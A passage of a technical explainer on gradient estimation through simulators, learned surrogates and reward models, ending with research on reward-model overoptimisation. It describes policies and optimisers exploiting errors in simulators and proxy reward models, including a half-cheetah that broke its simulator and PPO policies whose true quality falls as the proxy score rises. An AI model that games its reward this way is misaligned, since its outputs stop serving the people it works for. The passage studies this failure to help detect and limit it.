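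For any single throw, though, a tiny change in strength doesn't change whether the ball clears the wall. The slope is zero for every sample, so the pathwise estimate is zero however many samples the developer takes. The whole effect comes from the jump, and the chance that a sample lands exactly on it is zero. The score-function gradient compares the rewards of stronger and weaker throws, and correctly averages 0.8.

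The samples also have zero variance, so a developer who judged the estimate by its spread would conclude that it had no error.

The jump can come from the reward as well as the physics. In *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) trained controllers to satisfy logical rules, for which the reward normally switches on and off. They made the switches gradual so that gradients could pass through, and reached up to twice the returns of methods that used the on-off reward.

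Many simulators replace jumps with steep ramps. In the textbook model of friction, for example, the force flips direction abruptly when an object starts sliding the other way. These simulators instead let the force change over a narrow range of speeds. A ramp makes the pathwise gradient unbiased again, but that may not help in practice. The table shows the throwing example with its jump replaced by a ramp centred on the same point.

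| Width of the ramp | Slope on the ramp | Average pathwise estimate | Variance per sample | Chance that 100 samples all give zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.02% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.80 | 79 | 45% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 797 | 92% |
| 0 (a jump) | none | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With a width of 0.001, 92% of batches give an estimate of exactly zero, with no spread. Most of the others contain a single sample on the ramp and give 10, more than 12 times the correct value. The average over all batches is right, but almost no single batch is close to it. The score-function gradient has a variance of only about 1.4 on the jump itself, even without a baseline.

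Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". An estimate has it if, with high probability, it falls close to some value that is far from its true average. They proved that such an estimate must have a large true variance. The developer doesn't see that variance because it comes from rare samples that are usually missing from the batch. Narrower ramps make friction more realistic but worsen this problem.

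### Long simulations and chaos

A gradient can also be too large. The derivative of a long simulation is a product with one factor per time step. If each step magnifies small differences by 5%, the product is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) has this problem as its central warning. In a chaotic system, small differences keep growing, so the gradient of a single run can explode even though every step is well behaved. The gradient of the average reward may still be moderate, because the huge gradients of the random runs point in conflicting directions and largely cancel.

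Suh and colleagues measured the effect on a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos. As the simulation got longer, the variance of the pathwise gradient overtook that of the score-function gradient. They also derived a bound on the score-function gradient's variance. The bound grows with the number of steps, the number of action variables and the size of the rewards. It does not involve the simulator's derivatives, so stiff springs and chaos do not inflate it.

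The usual remedy is to differentiate through only a short window of the simulation. Short-Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC), a method from 2022, does this and estimates the reward after the window with a value network like PPO's, called the critic. This limits the growth of the gradient but makes the result depend on a learned prediction. Deng tried several window lengths on a 100-step navigation task. The controller always reached its goal with 50-step windows and never did with 10-step windows. Deng attributes the failure to an unreliable critic, but each setting had only one training run.

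### Mixing the two gradients

Since the two estimators fail in different places, Suh and colleagues combined them:

mixed gradient = α · pathwise + (1 − α) · score-function, with α between 0 and 1.

If both estimators are unbiased and come from independent samples, the variance of the mixture is lowest when α equals the score-function variance divided by the sum of the two variances. For the variances of 36 and 1 in the earlier worked example, α is 36/37, or about 0.97, so the mixture is almost entirely pathwise. But in the throwing example the pathwise samples have no variance, so this rule sets α to 1 and the gradient estimate is zero.

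Suh and colleagues therefore added a limit on the error. Let B be the distance between the two estimates, ε a bound on the likely error of the score-function estimate, and γ the largest error the developer will accept. The method requires ε + α · B to be at most γ. If the pathwise estimate is 0, the score-function estimate 0.8, ε 0.1 and γ 0.3, then α can be at most 0.25, and at that value the mixture is 0.6. If ε exceeds γ, the method uses only the score-function gradient.

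In one of their experiments, a simulated block pushed another towards a target over 200 time steps, with a spring modelling the contact. The pathwise gradient did better with a soft spring, and the score-function gradient did better when the spring was 100 times as stiff. The mixture did about as well as the better one in each case. In a friction task, the pathwise gradient improved performance faster at first, but then the object slid off a box and performance collapsed. The last task was a simplified tennis game with a controller of 21 parameters. The controller trained with the pathwise gradient still missed many balls at the end of training, while those trained with the score-function gradient or the mixture learned to return balls from a range of starting positions. Training was slightly faster with the mixture.

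These are small problems, and several have a jump placed where it harms the gradient estimate. Onoda and colleagues repeated them and asked whether empirical bias also matters on standard robotics benchmarks. They confirmed the failures near jumps, but found that the mixed estimator needed a different γ for almost every task, from 0.005 for a ball thrown over a wall to 100 million for the stiff spring. With only 10 samples, the estimator could also stop using the pathwise gradient where that gradient was useful.

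Their replacement is a test that uses only the spread of the rewards and the slopes in a batch. If the rewards vary a lot, a smooth function must have slopes that account for the variation. The test accepts the pathwise gradient if

variance of slopes + margin ≥ 2(1 − c) · (variance of rewards) / σ² − 2 · (average slope)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the sampling noise and c sets how much departure from a smooth quadratic shape to tolerate. In the throwing example, the rewards have a variance of 0.25 and so does the noise. With c = 0.3, the right-hand side is 1.4 and the left-hand side is zero, so the test correctly rejects the pathwise gradient. When the test passes, the method weights the two gradients by their variances. A value of c = 0.3 worked on all the tasks, and anything from 0.1 to 0.9 gave much the same results. On the stiff spring, where Onoda and colleagues had expected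 bias, both methods settled near the weights that variance alone would give.

In the second experiment, Onoda and colleagues trained three simulated robots: a pole on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". They made the contacts harder than usual, by a factor of 10 for the ant and 50 for the hopper. They dropped the test for jumps and weighted the gradients only by variance, separately for each time step and each action variable. This simple method got the best results on the ant and the hopper. Suh and colleagues' estimator did no better than plain variance weighting, even with values of γ from 10 to a million.

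Onoda and colleagues conclude that variance is a larger obstacle than empirical bias on these benchmarks. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because it relies on the finding that Suh and colleagues' safeguard did not help. Onoda and colleagues had already shown that this safeguard is noisy and hard to tune, and they did not run their own, more reliable test on the same robots.

### A recent speed-up

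*∇Mimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026) offers strong evidence that simulator gradients can work despite hard contacts. Lu and Chen trained a simulated humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints to imitate 40 recordings of human movement. Their method reached a tracking score of 0.82 in 20 minutes on one graphics processor. PPO, which uses only the rewards, was still below that score after 6 hours on the same simulator and processor. SHAC stopped within 4 minutes in all three runs because its gradients exploded.

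Single samples caused the gradient explosion. In one update that stopped SHAC, one of 131,072 samples had a gradient 2.2 billion times the median, while the rest looked normal. The usual safeguard, which scales down the whole batch when its gradient is too large, would have shrunk the other samples' gradients to almost zero. Lu and Chen instead limit each sample's gradient relative to the median at every step of the backward pass, which biases only the few samples that exceed the limit. Correcting the derivatives of motors at their force limit changed about 20% of the gradients but did not improve learning.

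The task suits gradients well because the reward's gradient points towards the reference movement almost everywhere. Lu and Chen also had to write a fast simulator for this one robot. The size of a speed-up also depends on whether one counts weight updates or simulated steps. On four small tasks without collisions, Deng's method needed 3.9 to 15.9 times fewer weight updates than PPO but only 1.07 to 4.3 times fewer simulated steps, because PPO reuses each batch for several updates. Deng's report doesn't give the hardware or code version, so its numbers are weak evidence.

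### Exploiting the simulator

The points above concern the gradient of the simulated reward, and optimisers can exploit a simulator's errors just as they exploit a reward model's. The half-cheetah that cartwheeled until it broke its simulator is an extreme case. Usually the behaviour looks plausible in simulation but fails on the real machine, which roboticists call the reality gap.

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) argued in *The Transferability Approach* that the best controllers in simulation often score well because of effects the simulator models badly. They treated performance in simulation and agreement with reality as two separate goals, and estimated the second from tests on physical robots. About ten such tests were enough to find controllers that worked on a wheeled robot and a walking one. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey had reported in *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995) that their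 real robot behaved almost as it had in simulation when the simulation included noise about as strong as the real noise. Noise makes it harder for a controller to depend on details that only the simulator reproduces exactly.

Training with simulator gradients may increase this dependence. In *Improving Generalization of Robot Locomotion Policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Bochem, Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant with SHAC and with PPO, then changed the stiffness and damping of its contact with the ground. The SHAC controller had the higher peak reward, but its reward fell faster as the contact settings moved away from those where it performed best. Bochem and colleagues suspect that exact gradients lead to narrow optima, and that PPO's noisier gradients favour broader ones. A version of SHAC designed to find broad optima was more robust, but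 needed two gradient calculations per update. All the tests were in simulation, so they only approximate a move to real hardware.

Controllers trained this way can work outside the simulator. In *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe*, a 2026 paper on end-to-end control, SHAC trained a controller where carefully tuned PPO failed. The controller then worked on a real robot in the researchers' own outdoor tests.

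### Checkerboards in structural design

In structural design, an optimiser can exploit a physics-based model even when the model's gradients are smooth and exact. A typical program divides the design area into small squares and decides how much material to put in each, aiming for the stiffest structure from a fixed amount of material. It then solves K · u = F, using the finite element method, to find how far the corners of the squares move under a load. Here F is the load, u the displacements and K the stiffness matrix. The program minimises F · u, which measures how far the structure gives way. For this objective the adjoint is u itself, so the derivative with respect to the density x of one square is −u · (∂K/∂x) · u and needs no second solve.

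Without safeguards, the optimised designs often contain regions in which solid and empty squares alternate like a chessboard. The solid squares touch only at their corners, so in a real structure the joints would have no width and practically no stiffness. In the model, the joints are very stiff because each square's deformation is described using only the movements of its four corners, and two solid squares that share a corner are firmly attached there. When the whole pattern is stretched evenly, the forces from the two solid squares at each shared corner cancel exactly. The model therefore gives the pattern half the stiffness of solid material in every direction, with half the material. This is the theoretical maximum, which a real arrangement can reach in one direction at most.

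Díaz and Sigmund traced the patterns to this artificial stiffness in *Checkerboard Patterns in Layout Optimization* (1995). Many programs also make the alternatives look worse than they should, because they discourage half-filled squares by making stiffness proportional to the cube of the density. A uniform region at half density is then one eighth as stiff as solid material. A checkerboard with the same amount of material appears four times as stiff as the uniform region, so the gradient leads towards the checkerboard.

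A finer mesh fixes the problem if it divides each square of the design into many smaller elements. The model can then represent the sharp bending near the corners, and the computed stiffness of the joints falls towards zero as the elements shrink. The design has to stay on the original grid, because if the material can vary from one small element to the next, the optimiser produces a smaller checkerboard with the same error.

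A filter takes less computation. It replaces each square's density with a weighted average over its neighbours before the model computes the stiffness. If the filter reaches 1.5 squares and the weights fall linearly with distance, each square has a weight of 1.5 on itself, 0.5 on each of the four squares beside it and about 0.09 on each diagonal neighbour. Applied to a checkerboard of ones and zeros, this gives densities of 0.48 and 0.52, a nearly uniform grey with about an eighth of the stiffness of solid material. The checkerboard loses its advantage, and the optimiser produces solid bars several squares wide instead. The filter keeps the optimiser away from designs for which the coarse model's error is large, but it does not correct the error itself. It also rules out very fine details, including some that would have been sound.

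## What changes when a learned model replaces the physics?

Simulators can be too slow for comparing many thousands of designs, so engineers often train a neural network, called a surrogate, to reproduce a simulator's results. Like a reward model, a surrogate is a flexible function fitted to examples, and backpropagating through it gives a gradient that an optimiser can follow. But the simulator still exists, so researchers can measure how good the surrogate's gradient is by comparing it with the one they get from differentiating the simulator.

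### Accurate values and wrong slopes

Training on values keeps a network's output close to the right value at the training points. It does much less to control the slope. Take the reward from the earlier worked example, −(a − 3)², and suppose that a learned version of it contains a small ripple:

learned reward = −(a − 3)² + 0.05 · sin(200a).

The ripple changes the reward by at most 0.05, so an accuracy test would barely detect it. But its slope is 10 · cos(200a), which can be as large as 10. The true slope at a = 1 is 4, so the learned slope around that point varies between about −6 and 14 and has the wrong sign at about 37% of the points. In general, a ripple of height h and frequency k has a slope of up to h · k, so even a tiny error in the values can produce a huge error in the slope if the ripple is narrow enough.

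The ripple repeats every 0.03, so an optimiser that starts at 1 and adjusts a single number in small steps, without any noise, would get stuck on a ripple within about 0.03 of its starting point and never get near 3.

Random sampling helps. If a policy draws a from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the average of the ripple is

0.05 · sin(200μ) · exp(−(200s)² / 2).

With s = 0.01, the last factor is 0.14, and the largest error in the slope falls from 10 to 1.4. With s = 0.02, the factor is 0.0003 and the ripple has practically gone. Averaging over a policy with a standard deviation of 0.5 still leaves 61% of a broad error such as 0.5 · sin(2a), whose slope is at most 1. So noise removes errors that are narrow compared with the policy's spread, but the policy still follows the broad ones.

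The ripple still makes the pathwise gradient noisier. In the worked example, where the standard deviation was 0.5, the pathwise estimate had a variance of 1 per sample and the score-function estimate, with a baseline, had a variance of 36. With the ripple, both estimates still average 4, but each pathwise sample now includes the ripple's local slope, which raises the pathwise estimate's variance to about 51. The score-function estimate uses only the values, so its variance barely changes. A ripple of 0.05 is enough to make the pathwise estimate noisier than the score-function estimate.

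### A learned density functional

Quantum chemistry provides a real example of accurate values with bad slopes. A molecule's electron density describes how its electrons are spread through space. In principle, the density alone determines the energy. A rule that turns a whole density into one number is called a density functional, and nobody has a formula for the kinetic energy functional that is accurate enough for chemistry in general. Standard calculations avoid the need for one by computing a separate wave function for each electron, but the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of electrons.

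Snyder, Rupp and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Density Functionals with Machine Learning*, tried to learn the missing functional in a very simple setting, with up to four electrons that ignore one another in a one-dimensional box. They generated 2,000 potentials (the landscape of forces that holds the electrons), each with three dips of random depth, width and position. For each one they solved the Schrödinger equation and recorded the kinetic energy and the density at 500 points. Their model predicts the energy of a density n from its similarity to the training densities nⱼ:

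T(n) = sum over j of αⱼ · exp(−‖n − nⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where training sets the weights αⱼ. With 100 training densities and one electron, the average error on new densities was 0.15 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), for energies that averaged 3,390. Chemists usually regard 1 kcal/mol as accurate. A standard formula from physics was wrong by 217.

But a chemist doesn't usually know the density in advance and needs the functional to find it. The true density minimises the kinetic energy plus the electrons' energy in the potential. At that minimum, the derivative of the kinetic energy with respect to the density at each point equals a constant minus the potential there. The potential is known, so this gives an exact derivative to compare with the learned one. The learned derivative oscillated wildly around the exact curve, and adding training densities did not improve it.

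*Understanding Machine-learned Density Functionals* (Li, Snyder and colleagues, 2018) explains where the noise comes from. Nine numbers define each potential, so the densities all lie on a curved surface with at most nine dimensions, inside a 500-dimensional space. The data show how the energy changes along the surface but contain almost no information about the hundreds of directions that lead off it, so the model's slope in each of those directions is mostly an accident of the fit. Together, the errors from these directions outweigh the correct part of the gradient. Ordinary gradient descent left the surface within a few steps and reached densities for which the model had no basis for a prediction.

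The remedy was to discard the part of the gradient that the data don't support. At each step, Snyder and colleagues found the 30 training densities nearest to the current one. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and kept the top five. These five captured 99.98% of the variation among the neighbours. The projected gradient is then

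sum over the five directions u of u · (u · gradient),

and it agreed very closely with the exact derivative projected in the same way. Li and colleagues added a correction after each step that moves the density back towards the surface.

| One electron, 100 training densities | Mean error in kinetic energy (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|
| Snyder and colleagues, on exact densities | 0.15 |
| Snyder and colleagues, on densities found with the projected gradient | 3.0 |
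| Li and colleagues, on exact densities | 0.13 |
| Li and colleagues, on densities found with the projected gradient | 1.4 |

Projection made the search work, but the search still increased the error by about a factor of ten or more. With 150 training densities, Li and colleagues brought the error after the search down to 0.81. By comparison, the error of the standard formula rose from 217 to 1,903 when it was also used to find the density.

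In a further experiment, the results depended heavily on how many directions the projection kept. With only 40 training densities and ten neighbours, keeping four directions gave an error of 12 kcal/mol. Adding a fifth raised the error to 23,000 kcal/mol, and 82% of the searches failed to converge. With 100 training densities, the fifth direction did no harm because the data varied enough along it. The right number of directions therefore depends on the data as well as on the problem.

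Snyder and colleagues could also recognise unreliable predictions by calculating how sparsely the training densities surrounded a given density. On 5,000 new densities from a wider range of potentials, the model's error clearly rose with this measure.

### Density functionals in 2026

Ickler, Hermann and Hamprecht (2026), in *All-electron machine-learned orbital-free density functional for periodic CHNO systems*, later trained a functional for crystals of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen on the gradient of the energy as well as the energy at each training density. The network learns only the kinetic energy and the quantum part of the interaction between electrons, and the program calculates the ordinary electrostatic energy exactly. To create training data, they disturbed the potential in standard calculations, which produced densities away from the minimum, like those an optimiser passes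 through on its way there.

They tested it on 6,211 new crystals, starting each search from the sum of the densities of separate atoms. The average density error fell from 6.7% of the electron count to 0.4%, and the density improved in every crystal. The average energy error after the search was 0.254 millihartree per atom, or about 0.16 kcal/mol. On the reference densities it was 0.255, so the search no longer reduced accuracy. The same network design, trained to predict the energy directly from atomic positions, had an error of 0.496.

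The optimiser still damps some directions rather than following the gradient completely. Ickler and colleagues say that meeting their stopping criterion does not prove that the result is a true minimum in every direction. The tests cover four elements at about one pressure, with the atoms held in place. Training had included crystals with at most nine atoms in the repeating unit, and the energy error rose to 0.414 millihartree per atom for crystals with 10 to 24.

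### Checking a forecast model against its simulator

Surrogates for weather and fluid flow have the same weakness. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied a layer of fluid heated from below, in which warm plumes rise and cool fluid sinks. They trained four types of neural network on the same 50 simulated runs to predict temperature and velocity a short time ahead, then ran each network for 100 steps, feeding its predictions back in as input. On 20 new runs, average forecast error stayed below about 12% for all four.

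Next they looked at how the average temperature of a small region after 20 steps depends on the state of the whole fluid at earlier times. Backpropagation through a network estimates the gradient that describes this dependence, and the adjoint of the simulator that produced the training data gives the correct one. The researchers compared the two using relative error, which is the size of their difference divided by the size of the true gradient, and cosine similarity, which is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

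| Network | Rank in forecast accuracy | Mean relative error of gradient | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 1.4 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | about 0.3 |

A gradient of zero everywhere would have a relative error of 1, so by this measure three of the four networks did worse than no gradient. The network with the second-best forecasts had a gradient no better than that of the network with the worst forecasts. The true gradient was a continuous band leading upstream from the target region, but the second-best network's gradient broke up into patches of opposite sign.

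The cosine similarity is more encouraging. For a small step of fixed length, a gradient with a cosine of 0.3 achieves about 30% of the improvement that the true gradient would, so an optimiser could still make some progress with it, at least at the start.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether backpropagation was at fault. They changed the initial states slightly and ran the networks again. Each network's gradient predicted that network's response to the change well, but the simulator responded differently. Backpropagation was therefore computing the networks' derivatives correctly, but the networks had learned the wrong slopes.

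The second half of the study concerns a network that forecasts El Niño up to 20 months ahead. No matching adjoint exists for it, so Chen and colleagues could gather only indirect evidence about its gradients. The gradients looked similar across 11 El Niño events, predicted the network's own response to changes in its input, and highlighted regions that oceanographers already connect with El Niño. The researchers describe this as consistency with known physics, not direct validation. That caution is justified, because the convection networks with bad gradients in the first half of the study would also have passed the test of predicting their own responses.

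A much smaller system leads to a similar conclusion. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a textbook example of chaos with three equations. The network's forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate the exact sensitivity of each forecast to its starting point. The network's sensitivities can differ most from the exact ones where its forecasts are best, so forecast accuracy isn't even a rough guide to where the gradient is good.

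### Training on derivatives as well as values

If values alone don't fix the slope, the obvious step is to train on the slope too. The loss becomes

error in values + λ · error in derivatives,

where λ sets the balance. The full derivative of a surrogate has one entry for every pair of an input and an output, which is usually far too many to match at once. Developers instead match a small random selection at each training step.

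Yang, Lu and Mou (2026), in *Derivative-Informed Training of Neural Operators On-the-Fly via Sketched Tangent Consistency*, compared two sources for the correct derivatives. Their surrogates were neural operators, networks that take a whole function, such as a pattern of forces, and return the solution of an equation. In the established method, a conventional solver calculates the derivatives in advance and stores them. The new method uses the equation directly. Write the equation as F(u, f) = 0, where f is the input and u the solution. If the input changes by v, the solution has to change by some w that satisfies

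(∂F/∂u) · w + (∂F/∂f) · v = 0.

At each training step, the program picks four random changes v, differentiates the network to get the w for each, and penalises any deviation of the left-hand side from zero. Training therefore doesn't require solving for the correct w beforehand.

The table gives the relative errors on new inputs, for the largest training set used with each equation.

| Equation | Values, trained on values only | Derivatives, trained on values only | Derivatives, with stored solver derivatives | Derivatives, with the equation as a check |
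|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow) | 0.26% | 0.50% | 0.25% | 0.28% |
| Nonlinear diffusion | 3.0% | 10.9% | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Helmholtz (waves) | 2.1% | 12.2% | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| Allen–Cahn (separating phases) | 0.27% | 10.8% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Burgers (steepening waves) | 0.58% | 182% | 178% | 74% |

After training on values only, the error in the values is almost the same for Navier–Stokes and Allen–Cahn, but the derivative error is more than 20 times larger for Allen–Cahn than for Navier–Stokes. For Burgers, the derivative error is over 300 times the error in the values. A small error in the values therefore does not show whether the derivative error is also small.

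Training on derivatives helped a great deal on Allen–Cahn and diffusion but much less on the Helmholtz equation. For Burgers, no method brought the derivative error below 67% with any amount of data. This error is an average that gives equal weight to every direction, including any in which the true solution barely responds, which may explain part of that figure. Even so, optimising with such a gradient would be unwise.

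Training with the equation as a check also lowered the average error in the values in all 15 combinations of equation and training-set size. For every equation except Helmholtz, the improvement was largest with the smallest training set. On diffusion with 128 training examples, the error fell from 9.7% to 4.8%, and to 3.4% with stored derivatives. However, training with the equation as a check took 5 to 17 times as long as training on values alone.

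Behroozi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling*, found that training on derivatives helped in tasks that were harder for the surrogate. They trained a network on the first 12.5 seconds of a turbulent flow and let it run on its own predictions for 25 seconds. Adding derivatives to the training cut the final error from 0.276 to 0.086. They also used the networks to reconstruct the initial state from a later one, adjusting the initial state along the network's gradient until the prediction matched. Training on derivatives improved this reconstruction more than it improved ordinary prediction, as one would expect if inaccurate derivatives had been the main problem, because the reconstruction depends on them directly. The advantage in ordinary prediction shrank with more training examples.

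### Where learned gradients are useful

Weather forecasters can use such gradients to estimate the initial state of the atmosphere. A forecast needs that state in full, but stations and satellites measure only parts of it. In variational data assimilation, forecasters start from a first guess, run the model and compare the result with observations. They then use the model's adjoint to correct the initial state so that the forecast better matches those observations. Writing an adjoint for a conventional weather model is laborious, but backpropagation provides one for a neural network. Chen and colleagues report that researchers already use learned gradients for these corrections, but also cite tests in which machine-learning weather models had unphysical derivatives.

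Behroozi and colleagues applied the idea to the 2011 tsunami in Japan. Their network, trained with derivatives from a conventional solver, used a few early wave-gauge readings to reconstruct how the sea floor had moved. It then forecast how the waves would spread. They present this as a proof of concept that runs in near real time.

In these applications the gradient does not have to be perfect, because the optimiser's result can be checked without the surrogate. A corrected weather forecast can be compared with later observations. An engineer who uses a surrogate to choose a design can run the full simulator once on that design. If the optimiser has exploited an error in the surrogate, the simulator will give a worse result than the surrogate predicted, and the engineer can add the design to the training data and try again.

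### How a reward model differs

A reward model shares the surrogate's weakness but lacks most of the means of checking and repairing it.

| | Physics-based model | Surrogate for a physics-based model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of error | Finite steps and meshes, simplified contacts, missing physics | Too few examples, plus the simulator's own errors | Too few comparisons, plus labellers' mistakes and disagreements |
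| Does refinement reduce the error? | Usually, though not for the gradients of some collisions | Yes, if new examples vary in new directions | More comparisons average out random disagreement but not shared biases |
| Is there a reference solution? | A finer simulation | A run of the simulator | No, people can only judge again |
| Is there an exact derivative? | Yes, for smooth problems | Yes, from the simulator | No |
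| Where are the errors? | At collisions, jumps and details finer than the mesh | Away from the training examples | Away from the outputs that people compared, and wherever labellers share a bias |

The missing derivative matters most for repair. Yang and colleagues compared two methods that both need a known equation, and they say that systems with unknown physics are outside the scope of their work. Human preference has no known equation, so a developer has nothing to differentiate and no condition that the reward model's slope must satisfy.

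Measuring the slope of the true score by asking people would take many judgements. Suppose two versions of an image differ slightly and their true scores are 0.02 apart, so people prefer the better one only 50.5% of the time. Telling that apart from a coin toss, with a margin of two standard errors, would take about 40,000 judgements. They would give the slope in only one direction, while an image can change in hundreds of thousands. A simulator's adjoint gives the slope in every direction with roughly the computation of one extra run. Text is harder still, because there is no slope to measure when one word replaces another.

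Projection is also harder to transfer. Li and colleagues knew that nine numbers had generated every density in their data, so they could expect few useful directions, and they could test each choice against exact solutions. Nobody knows in how many independent ways the answers shown to labellers varied, or which of those variations the labellers responded to. A developer can still run principal component analysis on a reward model's inputs, but without exact solutions, it is unclear how to tell when the gradient includes one direction too many.

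The ripple example suggests that the score-function gradient gives language models some protection against errors in the reward model. The gradient averages over many sampled replies, so errors that vary erratically from one reply to the next should largely cancel. Averaging does not remove a broad error shared across replies, such as a bias from labellers' preference for long answers. The comparison is loose because replies, unlike the numbers in the example, do not lie along a line, and "narrow" and "broad" have no exact meaning for text.

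Averaging also does not address changes in the policy itself. The density search failed because it left the region that the data covered, and a policy in training can do the same, since every update changes which outputs it produces. Ickler and colleagues addressed this by training on the kinds of densities that the search would encounter. This took little effort because standard calculations can label as many densities as needed. The equivalent for a reward model is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, as Ziegler and colleagues did in one of their experiments. Each new round then needs people, and their judgements are still only samples of preference that do not include slopes.

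## How far can a reward model be optimised before quality falls?

A developer who wants to stop before the true reward falls has to know when that happens. This requires measuring true quality at many stages of optimisation, and people normally have to do the measuring.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty coefficient, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. The most heavily optimised policy whose summaries they published had a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point. In a separate test with best-of-n sampling, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected summaries using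 ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, than when they used a reward model.

This experiment showed that the curve turns down, but each point on it required new human labels. Working out the curve's shape, and how it depends on reward model size or the amount of data, would take far more labels than most projects can afford.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human raters by using a large reward model in their place. This gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on real human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. The researchers treated its score as the true reward throughout the experiment, so they could measure quality as often as they liked.

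They sampled pairs of replies from a policy and labelled the reply with the higher gold-model score in each pair as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They held back 10% for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by PPO without a KL penalty and by best-of-n sampling, and recorded the proxy and gold scores during optimisation. They shifted both scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold score to a variance of one.

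To compare different amounts of optimisation, they used the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, no measurement is needed. Rank each reply by the fraction u of the policy's replies that score lower. Picking the best of n makes a reply with rank u more likely by a factor of n · u^(n−1), and the average logarithm of that factor over the chosen replies is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Mroueh (2024) showed in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* that the formula is in general an upper limit. It is exact if no two replies share a score and the scores vary continuously.

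### The two curves

The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence, because the divergence behaves like a squared distance. Two simple formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gain = d · (α − β · d),
reinforcement learning: gain = d · (α − β · log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. This β is not the penalty coefficient in the standard objective. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how much the proxy's errors reduce it.

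The gain peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β · log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β times that distance. The gain falls back to zero e (about 2.7) times as far out.

The table works this out for two invented cases, with gains in standard deviations of the gold score.

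| | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, α = 1, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 nats | 20 nats |
| Gain at the peak | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | 5 | 12.2 |
| KL divergence at that point | 25 nats | 148 nats |

In this example, the gain from best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 samples per prompt. It is still 1.16 at 60,000 samples and would disappear entirely only at about 200 billion. Best-of-n therefore needs too much compute to be practical long before it does serious damage. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because every further training step moves the policy further from its starting point.

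Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the new gold scores well when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably does not describe the very start of training. The proxy scores were harder to predict than the gold scores, and neither formula extrapolated them well, but at large distances they grew roughly in proportion to d.

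### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit all sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Small reductions in β matter a lot because β appears in an exponent. In the invented example above, cutting β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 2.2.

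More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The average loss on test data was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons.

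Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started with better replies and gained less from optimisation, but it did not exploit the proxy's errors any faster. With only two sizes tested, both small by current standards, this result is a weak basis for predictions about much larger models.

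Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty in a separate set of runs. The penalty raised the policy's proxy score at any given divergence but left the gold score at that divergence unchanged. It also made the policy settle closer to its starting point, so in this setup it acted like stopping the training early. The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

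Gao and colleagues used the fitted curve to estimate the value of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy changes. If the policy covers the total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and α and β stay the same throughout, the formula predicts an extra gain of β · d · log k. In the invented case, splitting the distance to the peak into four stages would raise the gain from 1.8 to 4.3, which looks optimistic. The calculation, which they did not test, also assumes that the distances of the stages add up. They expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

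### Overoptimisation without a gradient

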